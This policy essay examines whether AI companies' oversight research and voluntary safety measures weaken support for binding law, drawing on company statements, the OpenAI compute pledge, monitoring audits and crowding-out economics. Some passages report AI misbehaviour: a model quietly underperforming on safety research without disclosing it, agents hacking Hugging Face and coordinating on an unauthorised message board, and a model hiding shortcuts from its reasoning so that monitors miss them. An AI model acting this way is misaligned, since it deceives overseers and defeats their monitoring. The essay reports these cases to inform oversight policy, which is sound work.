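The same month, OpenAI called for a durable federal framework built on the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by thezvi, reports that the plan includes independent audits, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and liability. In exchange, Congress would override state laws on frontier safety. Whether this is a good trade depends on the federal law, because a weak one would remove stronger state duties. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* went further, proposing that governments have legal authority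 to "block or deter dangerous deployments".

OpenAI had already begun to support laws state by state, a strategy that its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, calls "reverse federalism". In May, Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) described it as a backup plan, adopted because the industry's push for friendly federal legislation was failing. In July, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) presented the state laws as the beginnings of a national standard. Both descriptions could be accurate. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a campaign group, told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised by OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois law, which requires outside audits.

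In September, OpenAI's chief scientist made an argument that contradicts the critics' first premise. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI would keep looking for technical solutions to alignment and monitoring, but that "broader interventions are required". Much of the essay explains why the technical work isn't enough.

OpenAI's main bet has been chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reported that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method was diminishing, for several reasons:

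- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and to other AI systems, which the company does have to supervise.
- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- They can do more without writing any reasoning down.

Pachocki also said that training methods resembling Constitutional AI work well in the average case but can be brittle. He gave the example of the agents that hacked Hugging Face. They followed a rule against tricking people but took other actions that violated the spirit of their training. He concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wanted companies' safety frameworks to become "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

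Critics could still object that Pachocki makes unsolved safety problems one reason for building more capable systems. He wants to automate AI research partly so that AI systems can help solve alignment, and he thinks OpenAI must pursue this to stay at the frontier. He may be mistaken, but he is not telling officials that they can relax.

Three days later, Lehane (2026), of OpenAI's policy office, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that technical work inside individual labs "will not be enough" and that the prospect of AI accelerating its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. He acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the state bills it now supported, and said the company had changed its position because of the recent jump in capabilities.

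One of Lehane's requests closely fits the feasibility argument, because it would make OpenAI's competitors use something similar to a method OpenAI had already adopted. OpenAI had begun monitoring everything its Astra model did, including its written reasoning, and Lehane then asked for a law requiring developers to monitor for misaligned behaviour and show that their safeguards work. He also hoped that the company's new system for reporting incidents would inform federal rules.

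People can easily confuse a company's practice with a proposed duty, as the news coverage shows. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists alignment tests that a model must pass before deployment among the requirements OpenAI wanted Congress to impose, but in Lehane's text these tests are a step OpenAI had introduced for Astra. An official who read only the article would think OpenAI had asked to be bound by them. Stanciuc also observes, more usefully, that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

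Samuel Marks, who leads scalable oversight at Anthropic, was even less reassuring that month. Speaking in a personal capacity, he said that developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction" and that commercial pressure is one reason they carry on, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The headline quotes the company's own, much more comforting description of its safeguards, and officials who follow the subject hear both messages.

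### How often the link appears

The table applies the three questions to thirteen statements. The answers for Altman cover only the remarks that journalists and bloggers have reported.

| Statement | Cites oversight or alignment research? | Argues against binding rules? | Uses the research against rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to the NTIA, June 2023 | Yes, interpretability | Against one mandate only | Partly: research first, "without yet mandating" |
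| White House commitments, July 2023 | No, "societal risks" only | No | No |
| OpenAI to the UK, October 2023 | Yes, at length | No | No |
| Google DeepMind to the UK, October 2023 | Yes, briefly | No, but wants "proportionate" governance | No |
| Microsoft to the UK, October 2023 | Yes, grants | No, supports licensing | No |
| Meta to the UK, October 2023 | No | Not openly: commitments are a "reasonable balance" | No |
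| Kaplan (Anthropic) to the Senate, December 2023 | Yes, "already showing promise" | No, calls frameworks a "prototype" | No |
| Mądry (OpenAI) to the Senate, December 2023 | Three words | No | No |
| OpenAI before the Paris summit, February 2025 | Part of one sentence | No | No |
| Altman to the Senate, May 2025, in thezvi | No | Yes, "disastrous" | No |
| Altman to Congress, June 2026, in Stanciuc | No | Yes, against pre-release approval | No |
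| Pachocki (OpenAI), September 2026 | Yes, at length | No, wants "mandated safety bars" | No, uses its limits to argue for rules |
| Lehane (OpenAI), September 2026 | Yes, "will not be enough" | No, asks for mandatory rules | No, uses its limits to argue for rules |

Developers cite scalable oversight research in nine of the thirteen documents and oppose some binding rule in three, but only Anthropic's 2023 comment does both. In six of the nine, developers simply mention the research alongside voluntary commitments or their own safety framework. In two of those six, Microsoft and Anthropic also look forward to regulation.

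Altman did not rely on oversight research when he argued against approvals, and OpenAI did not rely on it in its 2024 letter against SB 1047. Both arguments work equally well whether or not anyone knows how to supervise a superhuman model. This is a problem for the critics, because it suggests that a developer could avoid a law even if the research did not exist.

The evidence therefore supports only a weak form of the first premise. Developers do tell officials about oversight research, and Kaplan's statement and the Paris update present it favourably. But OpenAI in 2023 and Pachocki in 2026 gave the most detailed accounts, and they were also the most candid about what doesn't work. Critics can still argue that the favourable mentions influenced officials in ways nobody recorded, but they would need evidence about the officials, because the companies' own words are not enough to support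 the argument.

### Sacks's reply to Amodei

By September 2026 some of the strongest resistance to binding rules was coming from the government side. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* had called for slower AI development and proposed a three-part plan for regulation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and former White House "AI czar", replied that companies worried about their models should slow down without asking for anything in return. Sacks wanted product liability rather than an approval regime to discipline the industry, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

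In November Amodei proposed legislation in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to serve itself.

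The accusation has some basis. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the first essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf favours regulation but doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself. A market leader can gain from rules that make it harder to catch up, and testing and audits cost a small company proportionately more than a large one. But a mandatory wait would first affect whichever company had the strongest model, and a government that could block training could block Anthropic's. Sacks would have a better case if he could show which parts of the plan burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic.

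The critics think that companies play up their safety work to avoid laws, while Sacks thinks that they play up the danger to obtain laws that suit them. His position also bears on the critics' third premise. In the simple model of an official's choice, a mandate can look pointless to an official who expects companies to adopt safeguards anyway or who thinks the harm is small. Sacks's talk of panic suggests the second reason. He leaves safety to developers, which could mean that he trusts them, but holding them liable for damage is also compatible with distrust.

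### What happens in private

Published statements show only the part of a company's lobbying that it is willing to have quoted. The public knows about Altman's message to Congress in June 2026 only because, as Stanciuc reports, "people familiar" with it talked to journalists. Federal lobbying reports in the United States list the bills a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but not what its lobbyists said. OpenAI's campaign in the states must have involved many private meetings. In any of them, a lobbyist could have told a legislator that the company's researchers had the problem under control, or could just as easily have been more pessimistic than the company's published statements.

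The thirteen statements contain no clear case of the argument, but they are too few to rule out that developers make it elsewhere, even in public. If they were a random sample of everything developers have told governments, the argument could still appear in about one statement in five, at the usual 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21). The sample is also not random, since seven of the statements come from OpenAI and all thirteen are prominent enough that the developers would have expected scrutiny.

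Better evidence would come from officials' own records, such as briefing slides, meeting notes, emails released under public-records laws, and draft bills that show a company's edits. In one small example, only the European Parliament archive unit's own papers showed that officials had mistaken a training method for a guarantee.

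## Whether the demonstrated methods are in use

The critics' fourth premise is that companies leave costly safety methods unused when no law requires them. The best-known evidence for this concerns OpenAI, which in July 2023 promised a large amount of computing power for research on controlling superintelligent AI. By most accounts, the researchers never received it.

### The 20% pledge

OpenAI pledged the computing power in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), where it also announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a vast scale. The plan depended on computing power, so the size of the pledge was a reasonable measure of how serious OpenAI was. The company repeated the pledge to the British government that October.

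OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article, a person familiar with the team's work says that nobody explained how to calculate this. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the total in the fourth.

The words "to date" also made the pledge smaller than it sounded. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power a year when it makes such a promise, and sets aside 5 each year. If it has 1,000 units a year by the end of the pledge period, those 5 units are 0.5% of the total. Readers easily missed this. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" when it paraphrased the pledge, and US senators later asked OpenAI about 20% of "its computing resources".

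It was also unclear who would get the computing power. OpenAI introduced the pledge and the new team in the same sentence, but wrote further down that the power was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and that it expected many teams to contribute.

In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, and Leike announced his resignation two days later. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned its members. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company described this as folding them into its wider research arm. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never got close to 20%, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. They spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not respond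 to Fortune's request for comment. They agreed that there was a shortage, but not on when it became serious. One of them said the team managed to publish its weak-to-strong experiment but lacked the computing power for its more ambitious ideas.

On 22 July 2024 five US senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour the pledge and, if not, what share of its computing power went to safety research (US Senate, 2024). They also asked for documents showing how the company would meet its voluntary commitments to the White House.

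Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20% to safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV reported. He added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The 2023 announcement partly supports him, since OpenAI said in it that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI also described the team's work there as additional to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. Kwon's phrase "AI safety" is broad enough to include those efforts, and his answer about the pledge gave no figure for what OpenAI had spent.

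Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes a long investigation of OpenAI that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker in April 2026. According to Tech Brew, they reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware. The team lasted about ten months. If OpenAI had spread the 20% evenly over four years, the team would have been due about 4% in that time, so even on this modest reading it got less than half of that share. But 1% or 2% is also consistent with a plan to provide most of the power in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027, so OpenAI can still maintain that it has not broken the pledge.

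This case strongly supports the critics' view of self-governance, because OpenAI made a promise that nobody outside the company could measure and later interpreted it broadly. It is weaker evidence for the fourth premise. The pledge concerned computing power for research, and a company can give one research team too little computing power while another team puts oversight methods into use. Tech Brew reported that when The New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." Three months later, outsiders were testing a system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for signs of misalignment.

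### Which methods companies use

Public evidence that a company uses a method varies in strength. Use is documented if the company describes a working system in enough detail for others to examine it, and stated if the company says only that it uses the method. Companies don't publish complete accounts of how they train their models, so if a company hasn't mentioned a method, it is unknown whether the company uses it.

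| Method | Status in late 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | Stated | Anthropic says it uses its constitution to train Claude |
| AI critique | Documented | OpenAI's code reviewer; Claude's review of millions of transcripts at Anthropic |
| Debate | Unknown | Published experiments only |
| Weak-to-strong training | Unknown | One trial on Anthropic's production training system, with no clear gain |
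| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | Documented | Company reports, and outside tests at OpenAI and Anthropic |

Anthropic very likely uses AI feedback, since it has explained how it uses its constitution at different stages of training. Pachocki's remark that similar methods work well on average but can be brittle suggests that OpenAI has experience with them too. It is much harder to find out how much of a model's good behaviour comes from such training rather than from everything else a company does to the model.

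AI critique is already in use, and OpenAI's automated code reviewer is a clear example. Anthropic also used it after Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models had done, and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 77 working years. AI was supervising AI on a scale that people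 could not manage, and the method is routine enough for a company to organise within weeks.

Claude's review identified the same four incidents as serious, and no others. That is encouraging, but four known cases are too few to test a search well. If the search missed 30% of incidents at random, it would still catch all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Claude also never saw the 98% of transcripts that the first scan had discarded.

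The critics' complaint is most plausible for debate and weak-to-strong training. Bodkin and colleagues state that there is no documented case of frontier companies using scalable oversight protocols in production, and this still fits the public evidence on debate. After a result like Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a company may not use weak-to-strong training simply because it doesn't work well enough yet. But Bodkin and colleagues' statement doesn't apply to all methods for supervising work that people can't judge unaided, because AI critique and AI monitoring are in daily use.

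### How companies monitor their agents

Monitoring usually relies on a second AI model, called a monitor. It reads the transcript of an agent's work, sometimes including the agent's written reasoning, and flags anything suspicious. Employees then review the flagged cases and decide what to do. Companies test these monitors partly on transcripts they have written to include harmful actions a misaligned model might take. These tests are useful but cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought to include.

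Much of this monitoring happens after the agent has acted. It can help a company find and restore a sabotaged file, but it can't undo a data theft. Anthropic therefore also uses filters that can stop an action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers both kinds of monitoring and assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes an external pilot test of one such filter, a setting in Anthropic's coding tool that allows or blocks an agent's next action.

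The most thorough published test of OpenAI's system ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. One employee each from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had access to OpenAI's internal code and the monitors' instructions, and interviewed about a dozen of its staff (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They found several gaps in the monitoring, which did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the test began. In October, OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this (Collins, 2026, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*).

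Monitoring, like OpenAI's code reviewer, may pay for itself, so a better counterexample to the critics' fourth premise is that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety after the 2026 incidents, as Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Delaying training puts a company at a disadvantage in a race, and no law had forced either company to do it. But they acted after public failures and while legislators were considering new rules, so their example doesn't show that companies would accept such delays in calmer times.

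### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has become slightly less confident in its own models. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low, although it thought the evidence could still support the lower rating.

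METR published a review of that judgment on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

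The risk from a model can be low because its capabilities are limited, even if its safeguards would fail to catch a problem. If that is why the risk is low, each more capable model weakens the case for reassurance unless the safeguards improve at least as fast. An official who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports the critics' second premise more directly than most of their own examples do, because even an expert who studied the published report closely would have formed too favourable an impression.

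The review was fairly brief, and its reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and METR says it did not change its own conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such harsh criticism through, but a veto makes an outside check depend on the company's goodwill.

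METR's access has since improved. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), Anthropic announced in October that it had begun to give six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors have, and it has no veto over the analysis they publish. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could reveal whether it had done so. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but added that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

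One outside check went better for Anthropic. METR (2026) reported in March on a three-week test of part of the company's monitoring and security. The test uncovered several new vulnerabilities, but none that severely undermined the main claims in an earlier risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The test addressed a narrower question than whether Anthropic could rule out misalignment.

### Results that embarrass the publisher

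On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its own models and monitors had failed at safety work, which a company publishing safety research purely for publicity would be unlikely to do. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles while helping with some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other, and it didn't disclose that it was doing worse work.

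An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no such difference. In GPT-6 Astra, the difference grew during reinforcement learning, though OpenAI could not find the exact cause. The poor work was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI conceded that for many of them an open refusal would arguably have been right. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the problem.

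In 2023 OpenAI hoped that an automated researcher would help solve alignment. The finding shows that such a researcher might quietly do the work badly. A company that relies on AI for safety research therefore needs a way to check that research, which is itself a scalable oversight problem. Claude also reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment for the August report, and the same caution applies to that review.

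*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on 13 October 2026, describes a training run in which Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally also applied the penalty to its written reasoning, which monitors depend on. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall did not mean that it took fewer shortcuts. A company seeking good publicity could have quoted the 61% alone, and an official would probably have taken it as evidence of success.

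Google used the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (Mowshowitz), lists several failures that Anthropic disclosed in August. The company had quite often exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure, and in one instance it had let agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored. Google's account helps to show why the grading pressure matters. If a model learns to leave things out of its reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning can miss them however many transcripts it covers.

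These reports count against the idea that safety research is only publicity, because they give critics, competitors and legislators evidence to use against the companies. Producing them also took work that a company interested only in appearances would have avoided. OpenAI had to design matched tasks to measure a weakness that few outsiders could have found.

Yet candour can help a company's reputation, and the public sees only the failures that a company has found and chosen to release. Some disclosures are less voluntary than they look. In October 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that the institute had already reported the behaviour in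 August.

Anthropic's September assessment of the cybersecurity incidents judged the models' behaviour misaligned. But in a letter to Congress that it later walked back, the company had described such incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Dario Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better. The letter shows a developer giving legislators a more comforting account than its own researchers' analysis supported, though it isn't the argument critics describe, because it didn't use oversight research to argue against a law.

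None of these disclosures shows that the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the poor work that its staff noticed, and Google's figures show how a training error can make a model's reasoning less informative. Finding one failure proves that someone was looking, but doesn't show how many others remain.

### Questions for an official

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR staff who investigated the Hugging Face hack, warns against rushing to verify companies' safety claims before they are precise enough to verify. Cotra describes the science of loss-of-control risk as "to put it generously, nascent", and points out that companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly prove false. An official can still ask for some precision. When a company cites a research result, five questions help to establish what it is worth as a safeguard:

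1. Is the method in use? The answer should distinguish routine use from an experiment, and name the stage at which the company uses it, such as training, testing or monitoring.

2. On which models? A company's most capable model may be one that it uses only internally, as Anthropic's was in July 2026. A safeguard may also be switched off for some purposes. Claude ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards in the tests where it broke into real systems, which is standard practice for such tests.

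3. How much of their activity does it cover? At OpenAI, METR estimated that 99.2% of internal traffic from the coding tool Codex was eligible for monitoring, according to Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*. For agents that used strong models through another internal route, the estimate was only about 75% to 94%, with considerable uncertainty. At the lower figure, a quarter of that traffic was outside the system. "Eligible" is also a weaker word than "monitored", and a monitor may read a transcript without recognising what is wrong with it.

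4. Who has checked it? The official should find out what the checkers saw, whether the company could stop them from publishing, and whether anyone has tested the repairs. Even preparing for an outside check can help. Anthropic discovered the transcripts that its first search had missed while it was gathering material for METR. Checks across several companies are possible too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

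5. What happens when it fails? OpenAI's agents coordinated their hack of Hugging Face over several days on a message board that nobody had authorised. Three outside investigators later worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to understand the agents' behaviour, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) recounts. An official should ask how quickly the company would notice such activity, who has the authority to shut the agents down, and whether anyone outside would be told.

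## Whether voluntary action weakens support for law

Companies use at least some of the safety methods they publish. The critics' third premise is that voters and officials who hear about these voluntary efforts want binding law less. Social scientists call this effect crowding out, and they have mostly studied it in polluting industries.

### Doing just enough

The best-known economic model of crowding out comes from Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a working paper that the Journal of Law and Economics published in 2000. They quote a technical director of the American home-appliance manufacturers' association, who believed that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government". Their model works out when that strategy pays. It has three stages:

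1. Companies choose how much pollution to clean up voluntarily, which may be none. They can't go back on the choice later.
2. Citizens see what the companies have done and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they do, both sides lobby, and the balance of pressure determines how strict the law is.
3. Companies make and sell their products, paying for whatever clean-up they have chosen or the law requires.

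Campaigning costs citizens money and effort even before any lobbying starts. They have to find out how the pollution affects them and which remedies would work, and then agree on a strategy. Companies are fewer and know their own costs, so they organise more easily. Citizens therefore stay at home whenever

value of the voluntary measures ≥ value of what a campaign would win − cost of lobbying − cost of organising

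Companies can take advantage of the two costs on the right by offering only enough to make the two sides equal, which is less than a law would have demanded.

Suppose a law would be worth 100 to citizens, and they would spend 10 on lobbying and 20 on organising to get it. A campaign would leave them with 70, so voluntary measures worth 70 are enough to dissuade them from campaigning. If companies spend 1 for every 2 units of benefit, these measures cost them 35. Fighting the campaign and then obeying the law would have cost them 60, with 50 going to compliance and, say, 10 to lobbying, so they save 25 by acting first.

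The amount that companies have to offer depends heavily on how hard it is for citizens to organise:

| Cost of organising | Citizens' net gain from a campaign | Voluntary measures that prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 20 | 70 | 70 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 90 or more | None | None |

In the last row, citizens would never campaign, so companies do nothing. Maxwell and colleagues found that voluntary action can also disappear when citizens can organise very cheaply. Doing enough to prevent a campaign may then cost companies more than fighting one, so they may wait for the law.

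Companies also have trouble cooperating because each would like its competitors to pay for the measures that prevent legislation. Companies acting separately can therefore prevent a campaign for legislation in fewer circumstances than companies acting together. Maxwell and colleagues took this as a reason for antitrust authorities to let an industry coordinate its voluntary standards. Benton raises a version of the same problem in complaining that AI companies could face antitrust liability for agreeing to hold back.

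### Who gains when companies act first

Maxwell and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about companies than the critics do. They proved in their model that when companies prevent a campaign by acting voluntarily, both the companies and the citizens can end up better off than if the companies had done nothing and the citizens had won a law against them.

Companies gain from voluntary measures, since they wouldn't take them otherwise. In the example above, citizens only break even, with 70 either way, but the example leaves out an effect that works in their favour. Once companies have taken some voluntary measures, a campaign starts from a better position, so citizens would spend less on lobbying and end up with more protection in total. If the campaign would now win them 104 instead of 100, and lobbying would cost 8 instead of 10, their net gain from campaigning rises to 76, and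 companies have to offer 76 to prevent it. Citizens are then 6 better off than if they had fought companies that had taken no measures, and the companies still pay only 38.

The proof requires that lobbying by one side doesn't greatly change how well the other side's lobbying works. It also compares self-regulation with the law that lobbying would have produced, not with the best possible law. Maxwell and colleagues expected lobbying to produce too little protection, because getting everyone to contribute is harder for many citizens than for a few companies. They acknowledged that self-regulation may leave society even further from the ideal.

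*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models regulation, self-regulation and boycotts together, and concludes that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. That tradeoff may be fair for a slow-moving form of pollution, but it is less attractive for a danger that Amodei thought in 2024 could be one to three years away.

### What citizens cannot see

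The 1998 model assumes that citizens can observe companies' voluntary measures and that companies are bound by them. Both assumptions matter a great deal for AI. Maxwell and colleagues had in mind measures such as a cleaner production process built into a factory, or a contract that lets an environmental group decide how a company cuts its timber.

Oversight methods are much harder to observe. Nobody outside a company can see whether a monitor reads every transcript or how many sabotaged files it misses. Suppose citizens believe a company's measures are worth 76 when they are really worth 20. They don't campaign, and they receive 20, although a campaign would have left them with at least 70. The company pays 10 instead of 38. Citizens now lose from the voluntary measures, and the company gains more by appearing safe than by adopting measures that work.

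If citizens distrust companies and count only half of what they claim, measures worth 76 appear to be worth 38 and the campaign goes ahead. A company that expects this has little political reason to take the measures. An honest company therefore has its own interest in credible outside checks. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report gives citizens some grounds for distrust.

The assumption that companies can't back out is also wrong, as the histories of Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's computing pledge show. When a company abandons a measure after the threat of law has passed, citizens have to organise again.

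The commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 show how vague voluntary commitments can be. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) explains that the first round covered only generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. A company could therefore sign in July 2023 without the commitments applying to anything it already sold. The commitments also stated that companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. On paper, this made them a stopgap, but with no end date they could last as long as legislators were content with them. Outsiders scoring compliance also have to rely largely on what companies disclose.

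*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, a 2019 article on corporate practices such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry, makes a related point about the economic models. When voluntary action crowds out a law, it may save everyone the expense of making and enforcing that law, but its benefits may be smaller than those of regulation, and they depend on the companies' efforts being genuine.

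### Evidence from the chemical industry

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their theory on American factories. In 1986 Congress required companies to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals, and the government began publishing the figures in 1989. This made it much easier to find out who was polluting. From 1987 to 1992 total releases of 17 of the most important chemicals fell by 40%, although according to the paper no regulation of those chemicals drove the reductions.

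The theory predicts larger cuts in pollution where the threat of a law is more serious. Maxwell and colleagues used each state's per-capita membership in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, as a proxy for that threat. They adjusted for the possibility that pollution itself affects who joins. States with higher membership had significantly lower releases per dollar of goods their factories shipped.

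A voluntary federal scheme supports the same conclusion. In February 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut releases of the 17 chemicals, with no penalty for refusing or failing. Between 1991 and 1994 releases of these chemicals fell by 42%, compared with 22% for the other chemicals that companies had to report. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the scheme may have worked partly as a warning that regulation could follow, though they note that critics accused the agency of overstating the results.

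This evidence concerns the first half of the theory, that the threat of a law makes companies act. The figures don't show that voluntary cuts then stopped any state from legislating, which is the half the critics need. They do weaken the argument that voluntary action makes a law unnecessary, because if companies act out of fear of a law, convincing officials not to pass one removes the reason to act. The training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 fit the first half of the theory, since they came while legislators were considering new rules.

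The chemical industry also has a well-known case of self-regulation with little substance. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body, ran a programme called Responsible Care, under which member companies promised to improve their environmental and safety practices. Maxwell and colleagues cite a 1990 article reporting that one member, Union Carbide, had already used the programme as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices.

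King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used public data on toxic releases to compare members of Responsible Care with chemical companies that had not joined. They found no sign that membership sped up improvement; if anything, members improved more slowly. They concluded that effective self-regulation is hard for an industry to maintain without explicit penalties for companies that fall short. Without such penalties, weak companies can join for the reputation and leave the effort to others.

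The comparison is limited because companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that affected their progress. Both groups also faced the same public reporting of their releases, and the comparison measures companies' conduct rather than anyone's support for a law. Together with the Union Carbide case, however, it shows that a programme can be useful in arguing against stricter rules even when its members do no better than other companies. Outsiders could make the comparison only because a law required every company to report its releases, and there is no comparable register of how often AI companies' monitors fail.

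### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

The most direct evidence for the third premise comes from Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018). *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules. The conservation group Audubon helped to reach the activists. The experiments tested how learning that companies had adopted a voluntary programme changed people's support for government regulation on six environmental issues.

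Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much harsher regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. Malhotra and colleagues call this an understudied source of corporate power, but say their results also show the strategy's limits.

This is much better evidence than a collection of company statements. Critics of AI companies have usually had to infer what officials think, whereas Malhotra and colleagues asked officials and found the effect. In the earlier model of an official's choice, a voluntary programme appears to raise q, the share of companies that the official expects to adopt a measure without a law.

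The finding about whole industries also makes sense. If only one company acts, a law is still needed to cover the rest. If they all act, the case for a law depends on whether their promises are strict enough and whether they will keep them, which is harder for a busy official to judge.

People may have good reason to support a law less after hearing about a voluntary programme, as the citizens in Maxwell and colleagues' model do. If a modest measure solves most of a problem, a harsh law may no longer be worth the burden it imposes. To show that reassurance does harm, a study would also have to show that the programme delivers less than people think.

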